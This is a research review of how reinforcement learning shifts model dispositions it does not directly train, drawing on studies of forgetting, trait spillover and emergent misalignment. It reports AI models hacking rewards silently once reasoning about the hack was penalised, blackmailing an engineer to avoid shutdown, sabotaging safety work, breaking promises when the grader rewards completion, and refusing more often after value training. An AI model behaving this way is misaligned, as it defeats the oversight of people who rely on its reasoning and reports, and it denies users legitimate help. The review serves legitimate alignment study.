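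| Rollout | Share | Advantage with a penalty of 0.3 | Advantage with a penalty of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 50% | −0.12 | +0.10 |
| Hack, discussed | 44% | +0.08 | −0.20 |
| Hack, silent | 6% | +0.38 | +0.60 |

With the smaller penalty, training still reinforces both kinds of hack and discourages honest work. The larger penalty makes training discourage the hacks that the model discusses, but it gives the silent ones an even bigger advantage. As long as the grader can't detect silent hacks, no penalty on discussing hacks will make training discourage the silent ones.

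Inside the network, the inclination to hack is linked both to the action and to the words that express it. The reward strengthens the link to the action, and the penalty weakens the link to the words. The net effect on the inclination depends on which pressure is greater, so penalising the words could in principle weaken it too. This is most plausible if the model has to write out its plan to carry it out, since removing the plan would then remove the hack. In Google's run the signs of hacking increased, so any such effect was too weak to outweigh the rest of training.

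Training therefore reduced one expression of the disposition, the model's written reasoning about hacking, while the hacking itself continued. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning alone would have thought it had improved. It is less clear what happened inside the model during the silent hacks. It may have made the same plan without writing it down, or the hack may have become a routine that no longer needed a plan. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space* raises a similar worry that training a model to describe itself as helpful and well-meaning might change its stated motives but not the ones that drive its behaviour.

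Accidents like Google's are fairly common. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function during the training of Claude Mythos, and that the same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. After a similar accident, OpenAI checked whether its models' reasoning was still informative enough to monitor. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* describes a failure that such a check could miss. Suppose a model mentions a misaligned goal in one rollout in a thousand, and training teaches it to stop. The rest of its reasoning would stay the same, so a general score for how easy the reasoning is to monitor wouldn't change. Even before the accident, someone who read 500 rollouts would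 have had a 61% chance of finding no mention of the goal.

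## How well do unexercised skills and behaviours survive in practice?

Because parameters are shared, reward training can change almost any disposition, but the changes could be too small to notice. The most direct measurements of such changes come from research on catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses old abilities as it learns something new. Researchers train a model on one task, then test it on tasks it didn't practise.

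### Reinforcement learning forgets less than supervised fine-tuning

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained dozens of copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, with different settings, on each of three tasks: mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. Some copies learned by GRPO, with a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty, and others by supervised fine-tuning on worked answers. They then tested every copy on six benchmarks of other abilities, including general knowledge, common sense and programming.

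As the GRPO models improved at the new task, their scores on the old benchmarks hardly changed. The supervised models' old scores fell as they improved, most steeply in mathematics. The same contrast appeared when researchers trained a robot-control model to pick up a can and tested it on opening and closing drawers. Increasing model size didn't remove the trade-off, which appeared on the chemistry questions in supervised models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

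Reinforcement learning also changed the models' internal representations less than supervised fine-tuning did. The researchers compared how each model represented random Wikipedia paragraphs before and after training, using a similarity scale where 1 means no change. The similarity was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning that reached similar accuracy on the new task.

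Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found an even larger gap. They trained Llama and Qwen models to follow instructions, answer general-knowledge questions or solve number puzzles, then measured the average fall in accuracy on the tasks outside training. The table gives their results in percentage points for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. A negative loss is an improvement.

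| Model and training task | Supervised: gain on task | Supervised: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain on task | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama, knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama, puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen, knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen, puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

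Averaged over the six rows, supervised fine-tuning cost the models about 25 points on other tasks and GRPO cost them about half a point.

### The nearest policy that solves the task

Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the gap to how far each method moves the model from its starting point. Many policies can solve a task equally well, and on-policy training tends to arrive at one close to the starting policy because it reweights outputs the model already produces. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to match a given set of examples, which can move it further away.

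One experiment tested this on a small image network that had learned to recognise clothing and to label a handwritten digit with any digit of the same parity, so that 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct labels for a picture of a 4. The experiment then trained the network further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing.

Suppose the network is shown a picture of a 4 and gives each even label a probability of 16% and each odd label 4%. Dropping the odd labels and rescaling gives each even label 20%. The KL divergence of this policy from the original is $\log(1/0.8) = 0.22$. Now suppose the supervised examples label every even digit as 0. A network that learns this perfectly is just as accurate, but its divergence is $\log(1/0.16) = 1.83$, about eight times as large.

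Across training methods, the KL divergence on the digits explained 96% of the variation in how much the networks forgot about clothing, while the size of the weight change explained at most 58%. The researchers also calculated the nearest fully accurate policy and used it to generate supervised examples. Networks trained on those examples forgot even less than networks trained by reinforcement learning, so supervised training doesn't necessarily cause more forgetting than reinforcement learning.

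The proof accompanying the experiments relies on strong assumptions. Each update must fit the reweighted policy exactly or almost exactly, and the set of available policies must have a geometric property that neural networks generally lack. The ordinary softmax gradient also widens the probability gap between the likelier of two correct answers and the other, which moves the policy away from the nearest solution.

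The relationship was also looser in language models, where divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between divergence and forgetting in their models, which means divergence explained about 27% of the variation. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained on its own earlier answers diverged less than a copy trained on another model's answers, but lost more on other tasks (34.6 points against 28.9).

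### Which part of on-policy training matters?

Both teams removed the differences between GRPO and supervised fine-tuning one at a time. Shenfeld and colleagues found that penalties for wrong answers made little difference. Models trained on-policy with only correct answers forgot roughly as little as models trained with GRPO, while models trained offline with both correct and wrong answers still behaved like those trained with supervised fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues removed the KL penalty and saw a similar balance of learning and forgetting, except in Llama models trained on instructions. Without GRPO's group comparison, models learned less but usually still forgot little.

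Training a model on its own text protects old skills only if the text was generated recently. Chen and colleagues had each model answer the training questions once, then used the correct answers for supervised fine-tuning. The models still forgot a great deal. When the researchers collected new answers at the start of each pass through the data, most of the forgetting disappeared.

Their simulation suggests a limit to this protection. They represented a policy as a curve whose humps stand for kinds of output. When the curve had only one hump, which covered the old skill, reinforcement learning had to move it towards the new task, and slightly more of the old skill was lost than in supervised training. When they added a second hump nearer the new task, reinforcement learning moved that one and left the first almost unchanged. The old skill began to degrade again when the researchers placed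 the new task further away. Old habits should therefore be safest when the model can already nearly do the training task, such as algebra for a model trained on many textbooks.

*Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (Nie, 2026) focuses on the contexts, or states, in which training acts on a model rather than on how much the model changes. Supervised fine-tuning acts in many contexts that the model would never reach by itself.

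Nie tested this with a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model, training it on school mathematics and checking its truthfulness and general knowledge.

| Training | Mathematics | Truthfulness | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.8% | 30.0% | 43.6% |
| Mild supervised | 51.2% | 29.5% | 44.4% |
| Harsh supervised | 42.0% | 24.5% | 36.4% |
| On-policy reinforcement learning | 47.2% | 29.0% | 44.2% |
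| Continuations from the harsh model | 46.6% | 27.5% | 43.0% |

The first four rows do little to support the theory. The model learned more mathematics from mild supervised training than from reinforcement learning, and forgot no more. The harsh version of supervised training used a high learning rate and five passes through the data, so the forgetting it caused may have nothing to do with whose text it used.

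In the last row, a student model wrote the beginnings of answers, the damaged model from the harsh run continued them, and the student learned from the continuations. The student scored higher than its teacher on all three tests. By Nie's measure, the outputs of student and teacher had moved almost equally far from those of the original model, so distance alone doesn't explain why the student kept more of the original model's abilities. But the study covers only one small model, and its measure of distance is based on surface wording.

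### A distillation study challenges the explanation

In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (September 2026), Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar argue that comparisons of supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning change too many things at once. They used distillation because it let them change only which model wrote the text. In their main experiments, 1-billion-parameter Llama students learned to answer medical and science questions and solve number puzzles from 8-billion-parameter teachers. Either the student or the teacher wrote each answer, and in both cases the student learned to match the teacher's next-token probabilities.

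The best average accuracy was 72% when the students wrote the answers and 73% when the teachers did. Forgetting depended mainly on the learning rate. At a rate of 0.00001, average scores on seven other benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. At five times that rate, they fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points. In a finer comparison on number puzzles, with learning rates up to 0.00006, off-policy training caused less forgetting in nearly every matched pair, but the differences were small compared with the effect of the learning rate.

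These results weaken the idea that training on a model's own text is enough to protect its other abilities, but distillation differs from reward training in two relevant ways.

In on-policy distillation, the teacher gives information about tokens the student didn't sample. Suppose that at some point in its own answer, the student gives a token a probability of one in a million, while the teacher gives it 10%. With the forward KL loss, a gradient step raises that token's logit by about 0.1 times the step size, even if the student never writes it. On-policy distillation can therefore directly teach a behaviour that is missing from the rollouts, which GRPO can't do.

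The other is that the teacher determines which policy the student is trained towards, since the student learns to imitate the same teacher no matter who writes the text. A right-or-wrong reward accepts any policy that gets the answers right, and *RL's Razor* is a theory about which of those policies training finds. If forgetting depends on the policy that training reaches, two students with the same teacher should forget similar amounts. The distillation results are compatible with that theory, even though they contradict the simpler claim that on-policy text is what prevents forgetting.

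The learning rate can't easily explain the whole gap between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning either. Shenfeld and colleagues tried rates from 0.00001 to 0.00005 for reinforcement learning and from 0.00001 to 0.00009 for supervised fine-tuning, then compared the best results from each. Chen and colleagues found that lowering the rate made supervised models forget less but also left them worse at the new task, even after more passes. But under the forward KL loss, a low rate gave the distilled students both high accuracy and little forgetting. It is unclear why distillation and supervised fine-tuning differ in this way. The students had at most 1.5 billion parameters and mostly wrote short answers, so larger models might behave differently.

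Piskorz and colleagues found that on-policy training could preserve one habit, answering in English. They told the teacher to reason in Spanish and checked whether the student began to answer in Spanish too. Under most conditions it almost always did. When the student trained on its own text with the reverse KL loss, which concentrates on tokens the student already favours, it mostly kept answering in English. They suggest that once an answer had begun in English, even a teacher with Spanish instructions gave English continuations a fair probability, so the student could match the teacher without changing language. However, the student used English constantly during training, so this result doesn't show that a behaviour absent from training, such as a warning about bleach, would survive.

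### Most of these tests measure skills

The studies of forgetting mostly test whether a model can still do something, such as answer a history question or write a program. A stable score on a skill is weak evidence of whether the model has kept a disposition, such as warning people unprompted.

Training may also exercise the skills that researchers test to measure forgetting. A model that practises mathematics has to read English, follow instructions and reason in steps, all of which help on a general-knowledge test. Working through equations doesn't give it similar practice at noticing that a stranger is in danger.

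Chen and colleagues included two tests of safety behaviour among their five untrained tasks, but they report each model's loss as an average over all five. If accuracy fell by 6 points on each safety test and rose by 4 on each of the other three, the average loss would be zero. Even separate scores for each task can miss changes in rare behaviour, such as a rise in misconduct from one case in a thousand to one in a hundred.

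OpenAI researchers ran a closer test of values by training tendencies into a model about the size of o4-mini before its reasoning training. One copy was trained on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behave well, another on the same number about systems that behave badly, and a third on neither. All three were then trained with supervised and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning questions, with no safety training.

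Afterwards, the three copies still differed in the expected order on multiple-choice questions about situations like those in the documents. In ordinary conversation, the copies given documents about good and bad behaviour scored about the same on most tests, though the bad-behaviour copy did better on one measure of concern for human well-being. When the models acted through software tools, their average scores didn't differ significantly.

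The planted tendencies thus lasted in contexts similar to the documents used to train them. In less similar contexts, reasoning training may have erased them, or they may have been weak from the start. A disposition learned from billions of pages of human writing could last longer than one learned from a single added set of documents, so this experiment may underestimate how well the inclination to warn strangers would survive.

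### Behaviour that developers want to change

The same locality is a problem when the surviving behaviour is bad. In Anthropic's tests, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to train the models not to do this.

The researchers first wrote roughly 10,000 similar dilemmas and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on answers in which the model resisted the temptation. Its average rate of misconduct across three tests (blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22% to 15%. Training on answers that also discussed the model's values and ethics lowered the rate to 3%, and a larger set of these answers lowered it to about 1%.

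However, training on cases similar to the test did not reduce misconduct in separate automated audits that covered a wider range of situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a production model trained on dilemmas of this kind, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. The blackmail test alone would not have revealed this misbehaviour.

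Training on very different material worked better. In the "difficult-advice" data, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model, which has no tools and nothing of its own at stake, advises them. These conversations produced the same improvement as the largest set of test-like cases with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the resulting model also did better in an audit. The result depended heavily on the quality of the advice. In the last step, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should behave. Without that step, the rate of misconduct was 19%.

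The researchers hypothesise that the advice taught ethical reasoning as well as correct answers. A refusal to blackmail one particular engineer can depend mostly on features of that scenario, whereas parameters that encode a reason not to coerce people can influence many kinds of decision. The experiments don't show what changed inside the model, but they do show that similarity of subject poorly predicts how far the effects of training will spread. Most of the experiments used supervised fine-tuning, although the researchers report similar effects from reinforcement learning on the same prompts.

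To test whether better behaviour lasts, they also prepared several versions of a smaller Claude model, some trained on documents about the constitution, and continued training each with reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, reports that the versions that began better aligned stayed ahead throughout. But this reinforcement learning targeted harmlessness, so it exercised good behaviour often. We can't tell from this result whether the advantage would have survived long training on an unrelated task such as algebra.

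Lindsey (2026) argues in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. In 2024, researchers planted bad behaviour that appeared only in response to a trigger, and later safety training did not remove it.

But the effects of training aren't always narrow. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents searched for training methods to counter ten failures, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. The agents could try many methods and keep the best, so the results show what is achievable rather than what a typical training run does.

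### A disposition can survive without being used

Suppose the model with the inclination to warn finishes its algebra training and its developers test it again. When a user mentions bleach and ammonia, the model warns them as readily as before. Later, the same model works as a purchasing agent and receives an order for both products, with a note that they will go in the same bucket. It places the order without a warning. The algebra training may have left the model's concern for people intact, and the new setting may not have triggered it.

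Claude's behaviour depended on its setting. Kutasov and colleagues trace the blackmail mainly to a gap in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. They also varied only the AI's name in one test scenario, and Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much better when the character was called Claude. The model had retained the good conduct it learned, but that conduct was partly tied to the name.

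Irrelevant details of the training prompts also mattered. The researchers took chats from their harmlessness training, kept the users' requests unchanged, and added more varied instructions and descriptions of tools the model didn't need. Reinforcement learning on a mixture that included these modified chats improved behaviour in the blackmail tests faster than training on the original chats alone. The additions made the training contexts slightly more like those where the behaviour was missing.

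The forum essay *RL creates split personas* proposes a mechanism for such divisions. Rewarding a model for cheating on a coding task teaches it partly that cheating is acceptable in general and partly that it is acceptable in tasks like this one. Training on other tasks then cancels much of the general lesson but leaves much of the specific one.

A small calculation shows how this could work. Suppose the log-odds of cheating are the sum of a general term and a term for the kind of task, and the model starts out cheating 10% of the time on every kind of task. Rewarding it for cheating on code raises the general term and the coding term by 2 each. Penalising it for cheating in chats lowers the general term and the chat term by 2 each.

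| Context | Change in general term | Change in specific term | Rate of cheating afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | +2 − 2 = 0 | +2 | 45% |
| Chat | +2 − 2 = 0 | −2 | 1.5% |
| A new kind of task | +2 − 2 = 0 | 0 | 10% |

Someone who tested this model only in chats would find it almost perfectly honest, but in the new kind of task it behaves just as it did before either stage of training. A real task would probably share features with both coding and chat, so the model's behaviour would depend on which the task resembled more. The essay reports no new experiments and describes its account as far from proven.

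The same distinction applies when a behaviour seems to disappear. Chen and colleagues trained a Llama model on number puzzles with supervised learning, and its win rate against GPT-4 in ordinary conversation fell from 41.6% to zero. The model may have lost its ability to converse, or it may have treated every message as a puzzle. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which a carefully chosen prompt or a little retraining restored abilities that fine-tuning appeared to have destroyed. If the purchasing agent recognised the danger as soon as someone asked whether the order was safe, its developers would have good reason to think that it still had the concern and that only the trigger was missing.

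## Do character traits shift when training rewards something else?

The ideal experiment for the bleach example would reward a model for one thing, measure an unrelated trait before and after training, and keep that trait out of the rollouts. Most real experiments fall short because they reward behaviour that is itself good or bad conduct. Some also let the measured trait appear during training.

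### From one kind of misconduct to others

In the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate. With the usual payoffs, each earns 3 points a round if both cooperate, but a player who defects against a cooperator earns 5. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans used reinforcement learning to maximise a model's payoff against a cooperative opponent, and the model learned to defect. They then tested it on the Dictator Game, in which a player divides a sum with someone who has no say, on Social Value Orientation, which measures how much weight a player gives to someone else's payoff, and on a narcissism questionnaire. The model was consistently more selfish and individualistic than before training.

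While training on the Prisoner's Dilemma, the model never divided a sum or filled in a questionnaire, so its answers to those tests got no direct update. But defecting against a cooperator is selfish, so one kind of selfishness did appear in the rollouts and earn reward. The model may simply have learned to maximise its own payoff in games. That would explain its choices in the Dictator Game, but it fits the questionnaire answers less well.

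In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied cheating on coding tasks that Anthropic uses in real training. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues report in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* that the models first learned about reward hacks from pretraining-style text, then practised in environments that rewarded such hacks. The models reliably learned to cheat, and at about the same point in training they began to misbehave in other ways, including trying to sabotage AI safety work.

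The cheating appeared in the rollouts, so it received direct updates. If the coding tasks gave the models no safety research to sabotage, the sabotage must have come from indirect updates. After ordinary safety training on chats, the models behaved well in tests that resembled chats but remained misaligned in agentic tasks, where a model acts through tools.

The instructions in the training prompts also affected how far the misconduct spread. Jagadeesh and colleagues describe inoculation prompting, a remedy in which the training prompts explicitly ask for the undesirable behaviour. A version of it reduced the broader misalignment that came from reward hacking.

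*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* looks for the same spread from reward hacking to broader misalignment outside a company's own training environments, and finds some. One of the most misaligned models was the open model Olmo, in its 7-billion-parameter size. Misalignment was more common in runs where the model reasoned about the hack than in those where a penalty applied.

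### Rewarding good conduct

Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI asked in June 2026 whether good conduct spreads too. They generated realistic conversations in twelve fields, such as health, law and engineering, to exercise fifteen traits, including truthfulness and openness to correction. They trained two models from the same starting point with the same amount of compute. One, the baseline, trained only on OpenAI's standard mix of reinforcement-learning data. For the other, the new conversations replaced 5% of that mix, and a grader rewarded the model for showing the traits.

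The second model beat the baseline on 44 of 53 independently designed evaluations, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points. After correction for multiple comparisons, 30 improvements and 3 declines were statistically significant. Many of these evaluations measured something close to the rewarded traits, so some of the gains are unsurprising, such as less deception from a model rewarded for truthfulness.

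A narrower run, in which the 5% consisted only of health conversations, gives better evidence of indirect change. The researchers tested the model on 19 evaluations unrelated to health. It did better than the baseline on 17 of them, significantly so on 14, and significantly worse on one. The average gain was 11.3 points. Higher scores in the table mean better conduct.

| Evaluation | Baseline | Trained on good conduct in health |
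|---|---|---|
| Not cheating on impossible coding tasks | 0.136 | 0.400 |
| Not deceiving in written reasoning | 0.595 | 0.663 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.940 | 0.983 |
| General misalignment | 0.840 | 0.877 (not significant) |

Health conversations contain no coding tests to cheat on, so rewarding good medical conduct can't have directly updated the habit of cheating on code. The other 95% of the data may have directly updated it. If that data included programming, both models had chances to cheat, but a model that the health conversations had already made more honest would have tried to cheat less often, leaving fewer hacks in its later rollouts for the reward to reinforce. An indirect update early in a run can therefore change which direct updates happen later, and the final scores combine the effects of both.

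In one control, the researchers kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and obedience to instructions instead of good traits. On ten representative evaluations, this model did not improve significantly over the baseline, while the model rewarded for good traits improved significantly on seven. The control model had the same opportunities to be truthful or fair, but no particular reward for taking them. Practice in morally difficult situations was therefore not enough to shift the traits measurably. A small shift could have gone undetected, since the conversations were only a twentieth of the data.

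Some of the gain from rewarding good traits may come from caution. The model refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the baseline, and its refusals in everyday chats rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. But when the researchers compared only cases in which neither model refused, the model still did better than the baseline on 19 of 20 evaluations. Its gains were smaller on the 16 evaluations that used data from OpenAI's products, averaging 3.6 points, perhaps because the model behaves best when a prompt looks like a test.

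The researchers also tried to undo the improvement by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice. A score for general alignment fell by 0.36 in a model that had received no reinforcement learning, but by only 0.08 in the model rewarded for good traits. The first model had received neither the standard reinforcement learning nor the rewards for good traits, so the comparison can't show which of them reduced the drop. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that large amounts of reinforcement learning might entrench some existing behaviour whatever it rewards. If so, training on algebra could make a model's inclination to warn people more difficult to remove later, even without strengthening it.

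### A preference that the text can't mention

In the experiments so far, the rewarded behaviour had an obvious connection to the measured traits. Kim and Choi (2026) removed nearly all of that connection in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*. They used GRPO to train two small models, with about 1 and 1.7 billion parameters, to write lists of invented syllables or of numbers such as 4.71. The judge was a copy of the student's base model that had been made to favour one animal, either by further training or by an instruction that began "You love elephants". A list's reward was the logarithm of the probability that the judge assigned to it. The students were not given any text written by the judge, and the rules for the lists excluded the animals' names.

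The researchers paired each run with another that started from the same initial weights but used a judge that preferred a different animal, such as a tiger. After 80 updates, they measured how strongly each student favoured elephants over tigers on 40 test items. Comparing the two students cancels the effect that the judges have in common, which was at least 96% of the judges' effect in this design.

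The researchers tried 48 combinations of student, judge, type of list and pair of animals, and excluded two because the students' lists were unsuitable. In 17 of the remaining 46, the students moved reliably towards their judge's animal. If the judges had no influence, about one of the 46 would have passed an ordinary 5% test in that direction by chance.

The shifts were very small. In a typical successful case, the odds of elephant over tiger differed by about 7% between the two students, the difference between a 50% and a 51.7% chance if those are the only options. One combination reached about 18%. The animals that students named in their sampled answers barely changed. In four successful combinations, where the smaller student wrote syllables for judges whose fondness came from further training, the change was under 0.2 percentage points.

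The preference reached the students through faint patterns in the scores. A judge that prefers elephants gives slightly higher scores to syllables that share letters with the word "elephant", and a judge's preferred animal also affects whether it favours larger or smaller numbers. The inner-product formula implies that the student's preference moves only if reinforcing the lists the judge favours also makes the student more likely to choose "elephant". When Kim and Choi removed only the part of the reward that differed between the two judges, the transfer disappeared. They detected no transfer when the judge came from the other family of models, because it favoured different lists.

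Calling this a transfer of taste may overstate the result, because much of the signal seems to come from simply naming the animal in the judge's instructions. When told that it hated the animal, the judge kept most of its preferences about the size of numbers. In six combinations that the researchers tested with different wordings, love for the animal transferred in five, hatred in three and a neutral mention in two.

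In this experiment, reward training changed an unexpressed preference, but only because the judge's scores carried a trace of that preference. The program that checks algebra answers gives every correct solution the same reward, whatever letters it contains, so it has no preference among animals to pass on. A model that scores conversations for helpfulness might have one. Kim and Choi also report that judges that favoured rude, harsh or persuasive answers passed undesirable dispositions on to their students, and that these did appear in the students' answers.

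### Twenty-four traits at once

Each of these studies starts from one kind of behaviour, so it is hard to know whether the side effects are typical. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, chose 24 traits, including cooperation, narcissism, appetite for risk and care for animals. They raised each trait in turn in three models and measured all 24 each time. They used four methods: an instruction, examples in the prompt, supervised fine-tuning on 50 sample answers, and GRPO with a judge's rating of the trait as the reward. Each GRPO run used at most 1,200 rollouts, compared with 416,000 in the algebra example.

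On average, the other traits moved about a quarter as far as the trait the researchers were trying to raise. Part of that movement must be noise, because the average ignores the direction of each change and the researchers did each run only once. But some effects appeared in all three models. Supervised fine-tuning on cooperative answers made models 0.84 standard deviations more willing to comply with harmful requests and 0.62 more punitive. Fine-tuning them to claim sentience raised self-preservation by 1.10.

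The other traits weren't strictly absent from training. The researchers discarded questions that clearly bore on more than one trait, but almost any paragraph hints at its author's character. A sample answer that shows cooperation may also sound deferential, and the model can learn both. Hunter and colleagues say they can't cleanly separate the effects of their data from those of the training process.

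Supervised fine-tuning and GRPO had different side effects, with a rank correlation of only 0.42 between them. GRPO's side effects were also more symmetrical: if rewarding trait A raised trait B, rewarding B tended to raise A by a similar amount. Predictions based on this symmetry correlated with the results at 0.56 for GRPO and 0.18 for supervised fine-tuning.

The inner-product formula may explain this. When the reward is the trait itself, a plain gradient step follows that trait's gradient, and the inner product of two traits' gradients is the same in either order. Supervised fine-tuning follows the gradient of particular sample answers, which may point in a different direction. The symmetry should be imperfect even under GRPO, because Adam rescales the steps and the runs lasted long enough for the gradients to change.

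Hunter and colleagues also tested how well anyone could predict the side effects. The table shows the rank correlation between each kind of forecast and the measured side effects of supervised fine-tuning.

| Basis of the forecast | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on other models | 0.71 |
| An instruction to show the trait, in the same model | 0.58 |
| Average effect of fine-tuning on the other traits | 0.58 |
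| GRPO for the same trait, in the same model | 0.42 |
| Predictions by Claude Opus 5.5 | up to 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning on neutral data | 0.34 |
| Correlations between traits in people | 0.32 |
| The model's predictions about itself | 0.24 |

A forecast with a correlation of 0.35 picks the larger of two side effects about 62% of the time, and one with a correlation of 0.71 about 76% of the time. The best forecasts all require someone to run a similar experiment first. Outsiders did no better in a contest the team held before publishing its results. megasilverfist (2026) reports in *Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover. (imperfectly but significantly better than chance)* that the best outside entry scored 0.36, or 0.28 if its blank cells count as predictions of no effect. The highest possible score was about 0.85.

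The neutral data are the closest to the algebra case. Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of each model on answers they designed to show no particular trait. In Qwen3.5-9B, traits still shifted about half as far as they typically did when the researchers trained a different trait. The model claimed sentience a little more often, refused fewer harmful requests and showed less care for the user.

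Many of Qwen3.5-9B's changes moved it back towards its base model, the version before post-training. Each trait's average change across all the runs aimed at other traits correlated at 0.88 with the difference between the two versions, compared with 0.43 for the neutral data. Fine-tuning of almost any kind seems to remove some of the character that post-training added.

If a model is sliding back towards its pretrained state, an inclination to warn people that came from pretraining should be fairly safe, while one that developers added afterwards is more likely to weaken. But the neutral runs used supervised fine-tuning, which usually disturbs a model's other abilities more than reinforcement learning does, so the same erosion might be much weaker in an algebra run with GRPO.

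### One character behind many traits?

The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues is one explanation for why such different behaviours change together. In pretraining, a model learns characters whose traits tend to occur together. Someone who cheats at cards in a novel, for example, is more likely than most characters to lie. If the network has one internal representation of the assistant's character that influences how it codes, gives advice and answers questions about itself, training can make cheating more likely by shifting that representation towards a dishonest character. This shift also affects the other behaviours that depend on the representation. In the inner-product formula, cheating and lying have similar gradients because both depend on the same representation. As evidence, Jagadeesh and colleagues cite Wang and colleagues (2025), who found directions of internal activity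 that correspond to toxic characters. Pushing a model along these directions increased its misbehaviour across many tasks.

A single scale from good character to bad doesn't fit the results, though. Hunter and colleagues found three clusters of traits that recurred in all three models and together explained about half of the variation. One combines narcissism, power-seeking and flattery, another contrasts kindness with punitiveness, and the third combines honesty, cooperation and respect for rules. When Jagadeesh and colleagues tested a range of OpenAI's models on many alignment evaluations, the strongest common factor explained 28% of the variation, compared with the 15–21% expected by chance. Behaving well on one evaluation was only weakly related to behaving well on another.

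The cooperation result is also hard for the theory to explain. In people, cooperativeness goes with kindness, so fine-tuning a model on cooperative answers should have made it kinder. Instead, the model became less agreeable, less caring towards users and more punitive. The effect of training method is another difficulty, since a shared character should produce similar side effects whichever method shifts it. Hunter and colleagues conclude that the persona selection model is partly right but leaves much unexplained.

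They also looked for the clusters inside an earlier set of 24 fine-tuned models by measuring how training on each trait had changed the models' average internal activity on neutral prompts. Every pair of changes pointed in broadly the same direction, mostly because fine-tuning on any trait had a large common effect. After they subtracted this effect, traits that oppose each other in behaviour were no more opposed internally than random pairs. Only one of those models' six behavioural clusters reappeared in their internal activity.

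If the theory is at least partly right, algebra should be one of the safer subjects to train on. Kind and callous characters can both solve equations, so rewarding correct answers should do little to favour either. The theory predicts larger shifts in character when the reward favours actions that some characters would take and others wouldn't, such as cheating, exploiting a partner or telling a patient the truth.

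### What ordinary reward training does

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied a run in which OpenAI trained its o3 model for capability, without any safety training. To find out how far the model's behaviour depended on its beliefs about what the grader rewards, they changed those beliefs. Asking the model directly would not have worked well, because a capable model may recognise the test and give the expected answer.

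The researchers took several checkpoints from the run and fine-tuned two copies of each on invented articles, memos and manuals. The documents for one copy described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and OpenAI leaders who value honesty. The documents for the other copy swapped what the grader rewards and what the leaders value. Neither set described how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. In the test, each copy had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then found that it couldn't finish the task without that tool.

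| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the two copies grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. By the late checkpoint, the model's honesty depended much more on what it thought the grader wanted, and it was more honest than the early checkpoint when it believed that honesty would earn reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same team, reports a similar pattern in a test where the model faces penalties unless it falsifies records.

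The researchers also used harmless preferences, such as whether to write single or double quotation marks in code. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the model became much more likely during training to follow the grader when the grader's preference differed from that of users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. When the documents set two of those other authorities against each other, the model's preference between them changed comparatively little.

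This is strong evidence that capability training can change a model's motives, but weaker evidence about unexpressed dispositions, because reward-seeking could easily have appeared in the rollouts. The o3 checkpoints openly reasoned about the grader in 30–32% of cases on tests designed to bring out reward-seeking. Wherever such reasoning helped earn reward in training, the policy gradient would have reinforced it directly.

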